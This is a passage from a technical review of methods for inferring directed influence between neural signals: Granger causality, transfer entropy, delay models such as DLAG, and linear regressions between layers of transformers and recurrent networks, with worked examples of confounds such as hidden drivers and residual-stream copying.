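where $n$ is independent white noise with variance 0.25. Changing $x$ by hand would have no effect on $y$.

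The variance of $y$ is 1.25, and its own past doesn't help to predict it, because $z$ and $n$ are both new at every step. Since $x_{t-1} = z_{t-2}$, the past of $x$ predicts everything in $y_t$ except the noise, which reduces the error variance to 0.25. Hence $F_{x\to y} = \ln(1.25/0.25) = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and the transfer entropy is 0.80 nats. In the other direction both measures are zero, because $y$ receives each value of $z$ after $x$ does. It would be wrong to conclude from these results that $x$ drives $y$, and more data would only make that conclusion seem more certain.

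Conditioning on $z$, which means adding its past to both versions of the prediction, solves the problem if the analyst does it properly:

| Included in both predictions of $y_t$ | Error variance without $x$ | Error variance with $x$ | $F_{x\to y}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past of $y$ | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Past of $y$ and two lags of $z$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Past of $y$ and one lag of $z$ | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
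| Past of $y$ and two lags of $z$, recorded with noise of variance 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 |

With only one lag, the model omits $z_{t-2}$, the value that matters. If the recording of $z$ is noisy, $x$ is still the better record of the driver, so it still improves the prediction. Conditioning on a suspected driver therefore rules it out only if the recording is accurate and the lags are long enough.

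Conditioning can also hide real influence. In their paper on causality graphs, Amblard and Michel describe three signals in a loop, where $x$ drives $y$, $y$ drives $z$ and $z$ drives $x$. Without $z$ in the analysis, $y$ Granger-causes $x$. With $z$ included, it doesn't, because all of its influence passes through $z$. The index also dropped to zero in the earlier example, where $z$ was a common driver and $y$ had no influence on $x$. A researcher who conditions on the middle layer of a network may therefore conclude that the first layer has no influence on the third, when it does have influence, but only through the middle layer.

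Recording every unit of an artificial network makes it much easier to include common drivers. But many analyses use only two layers or a selection of features, so any part of the network they leave out could be a $z$.

### Models that estimate delays

Lagged CCA gives one curve for all the signals that two areas share. If one signal travels forwards while another travels backwards, the curve mixes them. DLAG, a model that Gokcen and colleagues published in 2022, tries to separate them by giving each shared signal its own delay. (The name stands for "delayed latents across groups", and a latent is a hidden variable that the model infers from the recordings.)

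Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time-Varying Multi-Region Brain Communications via Scalable Markovian Gaussian Processes*, describe the model's structure. Each area's activity is a weighted sum of a few hidden signals plus noise. Some of these belong to one area only. The others are shared, and each area has its own version of them, shifted in time. If $x^i_t$ is area $i$'s version of a shared signal, the model assumes that

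$$\mathrm{cov}\left(x^i_t,\ x^j_{t'}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-t'+\theta_{ij})^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The covariance is greatest when $t' = t + \theta_{ij}$, so a positive delay $\theta_{ij}$ means that area $i$ leads area $j$. The constant $\ell$ determines how quickly the signal changes. Fitting the model yields a delay for each shared signal, and these delays can have opposite signs. The model also includes signals confined to one area, with the same kind of covariance over time, which helps to avoid mistaking local activity for communication between areas.

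DLAG is slow on long recordings because its computing cost grows with the cube of the number of time points. Its successors reduce this by rewriting the model in Markovian form, where each state depends only on the one before. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Region Markovian Gaussian Process*, present one such model, MRM-GP, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the recording. It assigns each shared signal a frequency $\eta$ and represents the delay $\phi$ between areas as a phase shift, using a covariance proportional to

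$$\exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\eta(\tau+\phi)\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the time difference. This suits rhythmic activity, but it makes direction ambiguous. Adding a whole period to $\phi$ leaves the cosine unchanged, so for a rhythm of 10 cycles per second, a lead of 30 ms and a lag of 70 ms produce exactly the same covariance. The analyst has to rule one of them out on other grounds, for example because 70 ms is too long for a direct connection. DLAG avoids this ambiguity because the delay shifts its whole covariance curve.

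The 2025 model, ADM, lets the delay of each shared signal change continuously during a trial. On a recording of 72 V1 and 22 V2 neurons, it assigned higher probability to held-out data than DLAG or MRM-GP. One of its two shared signals ran from V2 to V1, and its delay began to shorten about 200 ms after the grating appeared. Li and colleagues suggest that V2 sends V1 a strong feedback signal soon after the stimulus, perhaps a response to surprise. This is hard to reconcile with the lagged CCA results, where V1 led at that stage. The ADM analysis used 20 ms time intervals, so it was poorly suited to detecting a lead of 3 ms. ADM's better fit to held-out activity is evidence that changing delays describe the data well, but not that each estimated delay has the right sign.

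They also applied ADM to five visual areas in mice. The primary area led several others, as the anatomy suggests. Every signal involving the area at the top of the hierarchy appeared to be feedback, which they say fits its position. However, the top area should also receive feedforward signals, so a result where it lagged behind the others would have looked just as reasonable. The agreement with anatomy is therefore only weak support for the method.

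A more basic problem with calling the shared signals "communication" is that DLAG's shared signals have the same structure as the hidden-driver example, in which $z$ reaches $x$ one step before it reaches $y$. A model of this kind could correctly recover $z$ and the one-step delay. To conclude that $x$ sends something to $y$, the analyst must also assume that the shared signal passes through $x$ on its way to $y$, which is not part of the model. In their survey, *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) credit DLAG with learning "directed functional connectivity", but they list direction and causal links among the open challenges.

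### Lags between tokens

In language models, researchers often treat token position as time. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, fit a vector autoregression to features of a single layer. They assume that the layer's activation vector at token $t$ is a linear mixture of hidden features $z_{t,i}$, which follow

$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} B_{i,j,k}\,z_{t-k,j} + \sum_{j} M_{i,j}\,z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i}.$$

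The coefficients $B$ describe delayed effects from earlier tokens, and $M$ describes effects between features of the same token. The model learns the features and both sets of coefficients together. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the activations and favours coefficients and noise terms that are mostly near zero.

Same-token effects have no time order, so their direction has to be inferred another way. The team proves that the features and their links can be recovered if the links are sparse, the same-token links form no loops, no two features linked at the same token have identical sets of earlier causes, and the distributions vary enough with the past. These conditions concern hidden quantities, so they cannot be checked directly in a real language model. In practice, the team models the noise with a sharply peaked Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, because rotating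 a set of independent normal variables with equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

The team trained the model on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 50 million tokens and lags of up to 20 tokens. In US legal text, a feature for "appeals" had a delayed link to one for "affirmed", the word used when a higher court upholds a decision. Another delayed link led from nationalities, such as "Japanese", to nouns that often follow them. The same-token links included one from a feature for months to one for full dates.

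The team used text with a predictable order to test whether the method recovers known relations. The score was the coefficient of the strongest relevant pair divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The method scored 19.95 on legal text, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder (a model that breaks activations down into a small number of active features) followed by a regression. However, the score favours methods that push most coefficients towards zero, because this shrinks the standard deviation.

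The links are real regularities but weak evidence that information passes from one feature to the other. All the features come from one layer, whose activations at one position don't feed into its activations at the next. An earlier "appeals" can affect the later feature only through attention in lower layers. The word "affirmed" is in the document regardless of what the model computed at "appeals", so one feature would follow the other even without attention. The regression omits the text and the lower layers, which correspond to $z$ here.

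Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, avoid part of this problem by constructing their own time axis. They tracked twelve features that correspond to symptoms of depression and mania in text while a model answered the same 30 questions in each of 50 rounds. When answering a question, the model saw only its answers to the other 29 from the previous round. Influence could therefore pass from one round to the next only through the text of those answers and could not skip a round, which justifies using a single lag.

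During the first 25 rounds, the team artificially strengthened one feature at a time. Other features also became more active, mostly within the same group (depression or mania), and many stayed active after the intervention stopped. The team then mapped the lag-one links with a causal discovery algorithm, which removes a link if two features become independent once others are taken into account. The links were dense within each group and sparse between them. The interventions make this much stronger evidence of influence than a regression on ordinary text. But the influence passes through whole written answers, so a link between two features might depend on aspects of the text that neither feature measures. The analysis also doesn't show which layer inside the model affects which.

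Longer-lasting properties of a text create a further difficulty. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a layer's activations remain across a gap of $\tau$ tokens:

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\right],$$

where $\phi^{(\ell)}_t$ is the activation vector of layer $\ell$ at token $t$, after centring and scaling. In deeper layers the similarity faded more slowly. They attribute this to hidden variables, such as a topic, that stay the same over long stretches of text and that deeper layers represent.

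The first test of this idea used artificial sentences generated from a tree of hidden variables, with a known number of tokens governed by each variable. In a small transformer trained on these sentences, similarity dropped at the gaps expected from the tree. For one deep layer, the representations of the relevant variables accounted for 55–95% of the similarity, depending on the gap.

In tests on five pretrained language models, sparse-autoencoder features stood in for the unknown hidden variables. Features in deeper layers tended to stay active over more consecutive tokens. Shuffling the tokens' positions removed most of this trend, so it wasn't simply due to deeper features being active more often. Removing one persistent feature from the earlier activations lowered the similarity by 3–13%, depending on the model and the text, while removing an active but short-lived feature lowered it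 by at most 0.7%.

A persistent topic can therefore cause correlations between tokens without any signal passing between the features that represent it. Accounting for the target's own past reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Suppose a topic $s$ is constant throughout a document and has variance 1 across documents. Feature $a$ equals $s$ plus noise of variance 0.25 at each token, and feature $b$ equals $s$ plus noise of variance 1, with all the noise independent. For normally distributed signals and one lag, $F_{a\to b}$ is 0.25 and $F_{b\to a}$ is 0.08. Feature $a$ seems to lead only because it is less noisy. With 20 lags, the values fall to 0.04 and 0.01, because the target's own past then identifies the topic almost as well as both features' pasts together.

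Subtracting each document's average removes a topic that lasts for the whole document, but not one that lasts for a few paragraphs. Cagnetta and Acevedo applied this subtraction too, and the total similarity then levelled off in the second half of the networks instead of continuing to rise. They regard their measure as passive and ask whether it could predict how far a small change to an earlier token spreads, though they don't expect this to hold automatically.

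### Sample order as time in convolutional networks

Researchers have also applied transfer entropy to feedforward image classifiers, where the choice of time axis is much harder to defend. In *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024) used it while training convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. They set each neuron's activation to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, then computed the transfer entropy between pairs of neurons in the last two layers.

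They justify the direction by depth, since one layer's output comes before the next layer's input. But in their formula, the time index $t$ is the position of an image in the training sequence, so the formula measures whether a neuron's response to one image helps to predict another neuron's response to the next image. They shuffle the images at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), so consecutive images are unrelated. With fixed weights and a long enough series, the transfer entropy should be practically zero, however strongly one layer drives the next. The influence they have in mind occurs while the network processes a single image. In Amblard and Michel's terms, it is part of the same-step dependence, which has no direction and which transfer entropy leaves out.

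Several things could produce values above zero. The weights change during training, so the responses of two neurons can drift together. Estimates from short series are also biased upwards. For two unrelated binary series that are 1 about half the time, with one step of history each, the estimate from $n$ samples averages about $1/n$ nats. Several of the experiments used series of 90 to 200 images, which would give about 0.005 to 0.01 nats, though probably less in practice because the thresholds made 1s rare.

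The team multiplied the updated weights by the identity matrix minus the matrix of transfer entropies. Training then reached the target accuracy in fewer epochs on four of the five image data sets. On CIFAR-10, for example, it took 5 epochs instead of 6, but 10,550 seconds instead of 492. The reduction in epochs could be real even if no information flows between the neurons, because the multiplication changes the weights whatever the numbers in the matrix mean. Replacing the transfer entropies with random values of a similar size would show whether the estimates matter.

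*Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024), by the same three researchers, uses transfer entropy to study what networks learn. Each training sample again contributed one entry to the time series. Transfer entropy declined during each epoch, which they interpret as a sign that the network was discarding irrelevant information. They caution that transfer entropy is not a definitive test for causality. In their smaller networks, however, the series grew longer during each epoch, which would have reduced the estimation bias and could have caused a similar decline. The change in bias can't explain the similar pattern in their convolutional networks, where the series had a fixed length, but changes in the weights might. Shuffling one neuron's series relative to the other's would give a baseline for the bias, and computing transfer entropy with the weights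 frozen would show how much of the pattern depends on training.

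## Feedforward networks and transformers, where the architecture fixes the order

In a feedforward network, the architecture fixes the direction of information flow, which lagged methods try to infer from timing. A good fit between two layers still has several possible explanations, and in a transformer the residual stream makes a good fit almost automatic.

### What the order settles and what it leaves open

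Within a single pass, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and, in most language models, never back to earlier token positions. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* that a prediction's sensitivity to a token's state at some layer is exactly zero unless a path of computations leads from that state to the prediction. This rules out backward influence without any statistics.

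The order of the layers doesn't identify which earlier layer supplied a piece of information. Because the residual stream keeps everything written so far, layer 20 of a transformer may respond to something from layer 4 that the layers in between did not use. A regression of layer 20 on layer 19 would attribute the information to layer 19, because the state at layer 19 still contains what layer 4 wrote. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such links in Llama 3.1 70B, a large open language model. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input to each later layer, without letting the change spread further, and measured how much the later layer's own contribution changed. The layers that built on each other were not necessarily close together.

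Skip connections cause a related problem. A skip connection carries a block's input past the block and adds it to the block's output, and the residual stream is a chain of these connections. A block here is an attention layer, an MLP layer or the pair that makes up one transformer layer. Suppose a block receives $x$ and computes $0.5x$, so the state after it is $1.5x$. The earlier state predicts the later one perfectly, but we can't tell from the slope of 1.5 that two thirds of the result bypassed the block. We can recover the block's own output by subtracting the earlier state from the later one, but only because we know the skip connection copies its input exactly.

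Two layers may also be related only through a common upstream cause, most obviously the input. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, although no signal passes between the models. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that even image networks with random weights can look alike, because similar images produce similar activations in each network.

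### A poor linear fit measures nonlinearity

Without random elements such as dropout, each layer of a plain feedforward network is an exact function of the layer before it, so a low $R^2$ from a linear regression of one layer on the previous one can't mean that the unexplained variance came from another source. For example, if a layer squares a normally distributed input with mean zero, the $R^2$ is 0.

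This argument holds only if the source includes all of the target's inputs. In a transformer, one position's vector is enough for an MLP layer but not for an attention layer, where a low score can result from either nonlinearity or missing inputs from other positions.

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted a least-squares map from the input to the output of each MLP layer in three small language models. In GPT-2, the held-out $R^2$ was 0.996 for the third MLP layer and 0.22 for the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, but its scores followed a different pattern, with the second MLP layer, for example, scoring 0.45 against 0.95 in GPT-2. The scores barely changed when Whipp replaced encyclopedia articles with a novel or a book of puzzles, so they seem to reflect what each layer learned in training.

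Poor estimation can also lower the score. Whipp found that a linear map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps reached only 0.25 on the GPT-2 layer where the exact solution scored 0.95, because the activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Whipp also tested two MLP layers of a larger model, TinyLlama-1.1B, and found an $R^2$ of only 0.04–0.07. The median output unit in the deeper layer scored $-0.21$. Whipp concludes that these layers strongly resist linear approximation, but overfitting may explain part of the low scores. A map with 2,048 inputs, fitted to 12,000 tokens as in the main survey, would score about $-0.2$ on a target it couldn't predict.

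Nonlinearity also undermines an obvious test for skip connections, which checks whether adding layer 1 improves a prediction of layer 3 from layer 2. Suppose layer 1 is a standard normal variable $x$, layer 2 computes $x^3$, and layer 3 takes the cube root, which gives $x$ again. A linear regression of layer 3 on layer 2 has an $R^2$ of $3^2/15 = 0.6$, and adding layer 1 raises it to 1. Layer 1 improves the prediction even though there is no skip connection, because a linear function of layer 2 can't undo the cube.

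### The copying problem in the residual stream

The opposite error is more common in transformers. Let $h$ be the state of the residual stream before a block and $\delta$ the block's update, so the state afterwards is $h + \delta$. Suppose that $\delta$ is uncorrelated with $h$ and has 1% of its variance. A "prediction" that simply copies $h$ leaves only $\delta$ unexplained, and its score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.01}{1 + 0.01} \approx 0.99 .$$

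The map has captured nothing of what the block did.

The remedy is to predict the update instead of the new state. Stack the states as the rows of $H$ and the updates as the rows of $D$, with averages subtracted. The least-squares map from the old state to the new one is

$$(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top(H + D) = I + (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top D ,$$

which is the identity matrix $I$ (pure copying) plus the map that predicts the update. Both regressions leave exactly the same errors, but they compare these errors with different totals. Dividing by each total gives

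$$1 - R^2_{\text{state}} = \left(1 - R^2_{\text{update}}\right)\frac{\mathrm{var}(\delta)}{\mathrm{var}(h+\delta)} .$$

If the last fraction is 1%, a completely unpredictable update gives a state score of 0.99, and a half-predictable one gives 0.995. Every block, from entirely linear to entirely unpredictable, therefore scores between 0.99 and 1.

With a rank limit, the two regressions no longer give equivalent maps. Reduced-rank regression keeps the directions in which the predictions vary most, and if the predictions are nearly a copy of the source, these are close to the source's own principal components. The resulting "predictive subspace" describes the source and reveals almost nothing about the block. Salfati (2026) reports in *Variance Is Not Importance* that two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream hold 90% of its variance after block 3. A rank-two map there could score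 about 0.9 by copying alone, which might look like communication through two dimensions. But when Salfati reduced the stream to the eight dimensions with the most variance, about 95% of the total, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Ridge regression also breaks this equivalence, because it shrinks a state map towards zero but an update map towards copying. The update is the better target with either method.

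Real updates are often larger than 1%. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the angle between successive states is roughly 0.45 radians in the middle layers of Pythia-410m. At that angle, copying a state and adjusting its length explains $\cos^2(0.45)$, or about 81%, of the next state's squared length. They also found that the average angle is roughly inversely proportional to model depth. By that rule, a model with twice as many layers would score about 0.95 rather than 0.81, so comparing state scores between models of different depths would be misleading.

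Predicting the update removes the copy, but trivial relations can remain. A block that shrinks the whole state by 10% has the update $-0.1h$, which the state predicts perfectly. Csordás and colleagues found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B produced updates pointing partly against the existing state, while later layers tended to strengthen it. It therefore helps to check how well a single multiple of $h$ predicts the update before interpreting a full matrix.

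### An untrained network as a control

Repeating the analysis on the same architecture with random weights shows how much of a score the architecture produces by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses in a dead fish, argues for this test across interpretability research. In its example, a simple classifier used the activations of a language model with random weights to judge the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that trained and random models get similar scores for how easily their features can be described in words, so sensible-looking feature labels don't remove the need for the control.

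For layer-to-layer regression, we can estimate part of the untrained score in advance. Csordás and colleagues point out that at initialisation every attention and MLP layer writes an update of the same expected size, because each normalises its input first. If the updates are uncorrelated, the stream after $n$ of them has $n$ times the variance of one, and copying the current state predicts the next one with an $R^2$ of $n/(n+1)$. The last of 32 transformer layers adds two updates to a stream that already contains 62, so copying gives an $R^2$ of about 0.97 before training.

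An untrained network also scores above zero when the target is the update. In an earlier example, the linear fit to a single ReLU had an $R^2$ of 0.73, and a wide MLP layer with random weights should score about the same. So an update score of 0.7 in a trained network isn't evidence that training made the layer linear, and scores of 0.2–0.4 suggest that training made it less linear.

Randomising the whole network also changes the activity that reaches the source layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists narrower alternatives, including randomising the weights in a single block and using checkpoints saved partway through training. Reinitialising only the target block is a good choice here because it leaves the source activity unchanged. Checkpoints show when a relation appeared. None of these controls can distinguish a learned connection between two layers from a learned response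 to the same input.

### How linear the layers are

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues reported a near-perfect linear relation between successive layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and other models. They centred the two layers' activations, scaled each matrix to a total squared size of 1 to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and computed

$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y}\rVert^2 .$$

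The linearity score is the ordinary $R^2$ of a least-squares map between successive states, computed on the data used to fit the map, and it was about 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the residual part by subtracting each layer's input, the score fell significantly, and they attributed the original result partly to the small size of the updates. The score for the full state also declined during training in every model with saved checkpoints, so the high linearity was already present early in training.

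*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) found similar scores for the state. It fitted a single linear map to all the layer transitions in a model, separately for each of 57 exam subjects. In seven models, the map explained about 99% of the next state in the interior layers. Averaged over layers and five subjects, the relative error was 0.190 for the linear map and 0.245 for copying the current state. If these errors were the same at every layer, the map would explain $1 - (0.190/0.245)^2$, or about 40%, of the update's squared size, which is well above zero but far below the 99% for the state.

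Kayal and Dashti describe the first transition, where the score was slightly negative, as strongly nonlinear. However, they fitted one linear map to all 36 transitions, so the first may need a different linear map from the rest. They also found that a nonlinear method did worse than the linear one. But the nonlinear method failed, since its best error, 0.64, was far worse than copying, so the comparison does not show that the layers are linear.

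Studies that predict a layer's update disagree more. Salfati regressed each whole transformer layer's update on its input. In GPT-2 the $R^2$ was about 0.95 at every depth, while in Mistral 7B it rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last. Salfati concludes that early layers build features nonlinearly and late ones refine them almost linearly. Mistral's low first-layer score could also arise because attention brings in information from other tokens. The first layer's input at a given position contains nothing about those tokens, so even a perfectly linear layer could score badly. Deeper in the network, each position's state already contains some context.

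Salfati's uniform 0.95 for GPT-2 isn't directly comparable with Whipp's scores of 0.2–0.4 for its middle MLP layers, because Salfati included attention. Salfati's formula also divides by the update's total squared size instead of its variance, so reproducing a constant offset raises the score. A few output units with very large variance can dominate either score. In GPT-2's third MLP layer, Whipp reports an $R^2$ of 0.996 that comes almost entirely from a single direction. A rank-one map reaches at least 90% of the full score, while the median output unit has an $R^2$ of only 0.16. In Pythia-160m's first MLP layer, by contrast, an $R^2$ of 0.92 comes with a rank of 376 and a median of 0.89. Anyone reporting the overall score should report the median as well.

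A good fit doesn't guarantee that the linear map can replace the layer. When Whipp replaced the first MLP layer of llama-160m with its linear map, perplexity rose by 76 points, even though the map had an $R^2$ of 0.96. The same replacement in GPT-2, with an $R^2$ of only 0.79, raised it by 2.6 points. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, made similar replacements in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Replacing any one MLP layer in GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by at most 3.7%, but replacing the first one in Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%. The tokens that needed the nonlinear step in one set of texts mostly differed from those that needed it in another (correlation about 0.04), so the need depends on context, which a single $R^2$ averages over.

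The fitted map also depends on the earlier layers producing their usual activity. When Salfati replaced five layers one after another, the $R^2$ of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151 points, partly because each replacement changed the activity reaching the next layer.

### Attention heads that predict each other

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regression to smaller parts of the network. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The match between one position's query and an earlier position's key determines how much of the earlier position's value the first receives. The researchers recorded these vectors in Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B on 150 web texts averaging 200 tokens, which gave about 30,000 token samples per model. They then used least squares to predict each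 head's vectors from those of other heads in the same layer or earlier layers.

For keys in Llama-3.1 8B, the median $R^2$ was 0.57 with one predicting head. The mean was 0.71 with the three best heads and 0.76 with the five best. The single-head figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which gives a mean of 0.29 for heads at most two layers apart and 0.26 for those further apart. Perhaps the higher single-head figures leave out many weak pairs. The fits with several heads are less ambiguous, because each target is predicted from its own best heads.

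In the untrained network, by contrast, the average $R^2$ for one head is below 0.05, which is about what geometry predicts. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a random head captures a share of another's variance equal to its width divided by the model's, or $128/4096 \approx 0.03$ in Llama-3.1 8B. Five random heads would capture about 0.16, which is the fairer baseline for the score of 0.76. The difference is still large, and training must have created most of it.

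Two heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can feed the other. Their keys can still predict each other because both heads read the same input. For example, if the residual stream contains three independent signals $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with variance 1, one head's key could be $(a, b)$ and the other's $(b, c)$. The first key predicts the second with an $R^2$ of 0.5 because they share $b$, but directly changing the first key would not change the second.

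The researchers measured this kind of sharing from the weights by adding the ranks of the heads' key matrices and subtracting the rank of those matrices placed side by side. In the example, this gives $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ shared direction. In OLMo-2, the overlap between keys grew throughout training, while values hardly overlapped. A good fit can also come from correlations in the data. If $a$ and $c$ were strongly correlated in real text, the first head would predict the second well even if their keys had no direction in common.

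Early in OLMo-2's training, the best predictor of a typical head was a head in another layer, and later it was one in the same layer. The early part of this shift probably means little, because when every $R^2$ is near zero, the best predictor is more or less random, and most of the candidates are in other layers. The later predominance of same-layer heads is consistent with the growing overlap of their weights.

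Requiring the predicting head to come from the same or an earlier layer excludes backward prediction, but it doesn't establish that the remaining links are information flow. A key from an earlier layer never enters the residual stream. It affects later layers only by changing how much one position attends to another, so a later head doesn't receive the vector that predicts its own key. The simpler explanation is again that both heads read signals that persist in the stream.

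Such predictions can still be useful. A language model stores keys and values for earlier tokens while it generates text, and the researchers halved this memory by storing only half of the heads and reconstructing the rest from them. Average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the model. On mathematics tasks, reconstructing keys lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and reconstructing values lowered it by 4.3, which is consistent with the greater overlap between keys.

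### Linear maps from the middle layers to the last

Linear maps can also span many layers. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) used them in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* to study how task vectors take effect. Adding a task vector to a model's state at one layer makes the model perform a task without examples in the prompt. The team trained such vectors by gradient descent, mainly in Llama-3.1 8B, and hypothesized that adding a vector $\theta$ at layer $\ell$ changes the state at the final layer by approximately $W\theta$ for some matrix $W$.

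The team added random noise to $\theta$ in each run because fitting $W$ requires variation in the source. If every run added the same $\theta$, the data would cover only one direction and the fitted matrix would have rank one. Since the team introduced this variation themselves, a common upstream cause can't explain the relation. This is much stronger evidence than a regression on ordinary activity.

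They tested the map on film reviews that the model had to label "positive" or "negative". They worked backwards through $W$ to construct the vector that should raise the scores of both labels, scaled it to the length of $\theta$ and added it to the model's state. At most layers it worked about as well as $\theta$. Since the vector promotes both labels together, the result shows that $W$ can be used to find directions that lead the model to answer with a label, but it is less informative about how the model chooses between them.

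Yang and colleagues also split $W$ into a rotation and a stretch. Vectors added at early layers rotated considerably on their way to the output, while those added at late layers mostly changed in length. Copying probably explains part of this pattern. The residual stream carries $\theta$ forward unchanged, so $W$ contains the identity matrix plus the contributions of the remaining layers, and a vector added late has few layers left to rotate it.

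A second fit mapped the complete state at layer $\ell$, with the task vector added, to the complete final state. On separate examples, reading the model's answer from the mapped state was more accurate than reading it directly from layer $\ell$. Reading directly from layer $\ell$ is the copying baseline, since it amounts to assuming that the later layers only copy the state. The improvement therefore means that the linear map captured some of what those layers do to the state.

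## Recurrent networks, where each layer is both source and target

In a recurrent network, the order of the layers does not determine which one is the source. If layer $X$ feeds layer $Y$ and $Y$ feeds back to $X$, the current activity of each layer depends on the earlier activity of both. A regression of $Y$ on $X$ at the same time step then mixes the two directions of influence, so the path from $Y$ to $X$ can improve the fit.

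### Unrolling the loop

Unrolling rewrites a recurrent network as a feedforward one, with a separate copy of each layer for every time step. The loop between $X$ and $Y$ becomes two sets of arrows, from $X$ at step $t$ to $Y$ at step $t+1$ and from $Y$ at step $t$ to $X$ at step $t+1$. If the network updates $X$ before $Y$ within each step, the first arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$ at the same step. No arrow points backwards in time, so the ordering assumption holds again.

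Treating each layer at each time step as a separate layer leaves less data for each map. Two layers running for 100 steps become 200 layers, with 99 separate maps from $X$ to the next step of $Y$. Each run provides only one row of data per map, so 1,000 runs give each map 1,000 rows, whereas pooling the steps would give a single map 99,000. The network uses the same weights at every step, but the best linear map also depends on the activity, so it can change during a run if the units are nonlinear. A reasonable compromise is to fit separate maps for a few stretches of the run and pool only the stretches whose maps predict each other's data well.

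The unrolled diagram also shows that $Y$ at step $t+1$ has two immediate predecessors, $X$ and $Y$ at step $t$. The regression should include both, because many recurrent units keep much of their state from one step to the next, and the target's own past then causes the same problem as copying in the residual stream. Maps that span several steps are harder to interpret because they combine several routes. Over two steps, $X$ can reach $Y$ by crossing at the first step or at the second. If $Y$ also feeds back to $X$, the number of routes doubles with each additional step.

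In an artificial network, one can also compute the input from $X$ to $Y$ at each step by multiplying the activity of $X$ by the weights from $X$ to $Y$. This gives the input exactly, but its effect also depends on the rest of $Y$'s input and on the nonlinearity.

### A circuit of two units

Two linear units are enough to show what goes wrong with correlations. Each unit keeps half its value from one step to the next and receives independent noise with variance 1. The only connection has a weight of 0.3 and runs from $x$ to $y$:

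$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + e_{t+1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + 0.3\,x_t + n_{t+1}.$$

Once the circuit has settled, its variances stay constant, so the variance $v$ of $x$ satisfies $v = 0.25v + 1$, which gives $v = 1.33$. The same reasoning gives $y$ a variance of 1.6, and $x$ and $y$ a covariance of 0.27. The covariance of $x$ with the next value of $y$ is then $0.5 \times 0.27 + 0.3 \times 1.33 = 0.53$, and dividing by both standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.37.

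The covariance between $y$ now and $x$ at the next step is $0.5 \times 0.27 = 0.13$, and the correlation is 0.09, although $y$ never affects $x$. The correlation arises because both depend on the past of $x$. Adding a connection of 0.3 from $y$ back to $x$ changes the numbers as follows.

| | Connection from $x$ to $y$ only | Connections both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of $x$ with the next $y$ | 0.37 | 0.53 |
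| Correlation of $y$ with the next $x$ | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Difference between the two | 0.27 | 0 |
| $R^2$ predicting $y$ from $x$ at the same step | 0.033 | 0.207 |

The difference is a net measure, so it is zero both when influence is equally strong in each direction and when the two units are unconnected. The feedforward ratio that Semedo and colleagues calculated for V1 and V2 has the same weakness, so a ratio near zero is compatible with strong influence in both directions. The last row shows that a regression fitted at a single time step can mislead, because the score for predicting $y$ from $x$ rises about sixfold although the connection from $x$ to $y$ hasn't changed.

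Regressing each unit on the past of both units solves the problem. Let $\Gamma_0$ be the covariance matrix of $x$ and $y$, and let $\Gamma_1$ contain the covariances of their next values (rows) with their current values (columns). For the one-way circuit, the least-squares weights are

$$\Gamma_1\Gamma_0^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.67 & 0.13 \\ 0.53 & 0.88 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.33 & 0.27 \\ 0.27 & 1.60 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

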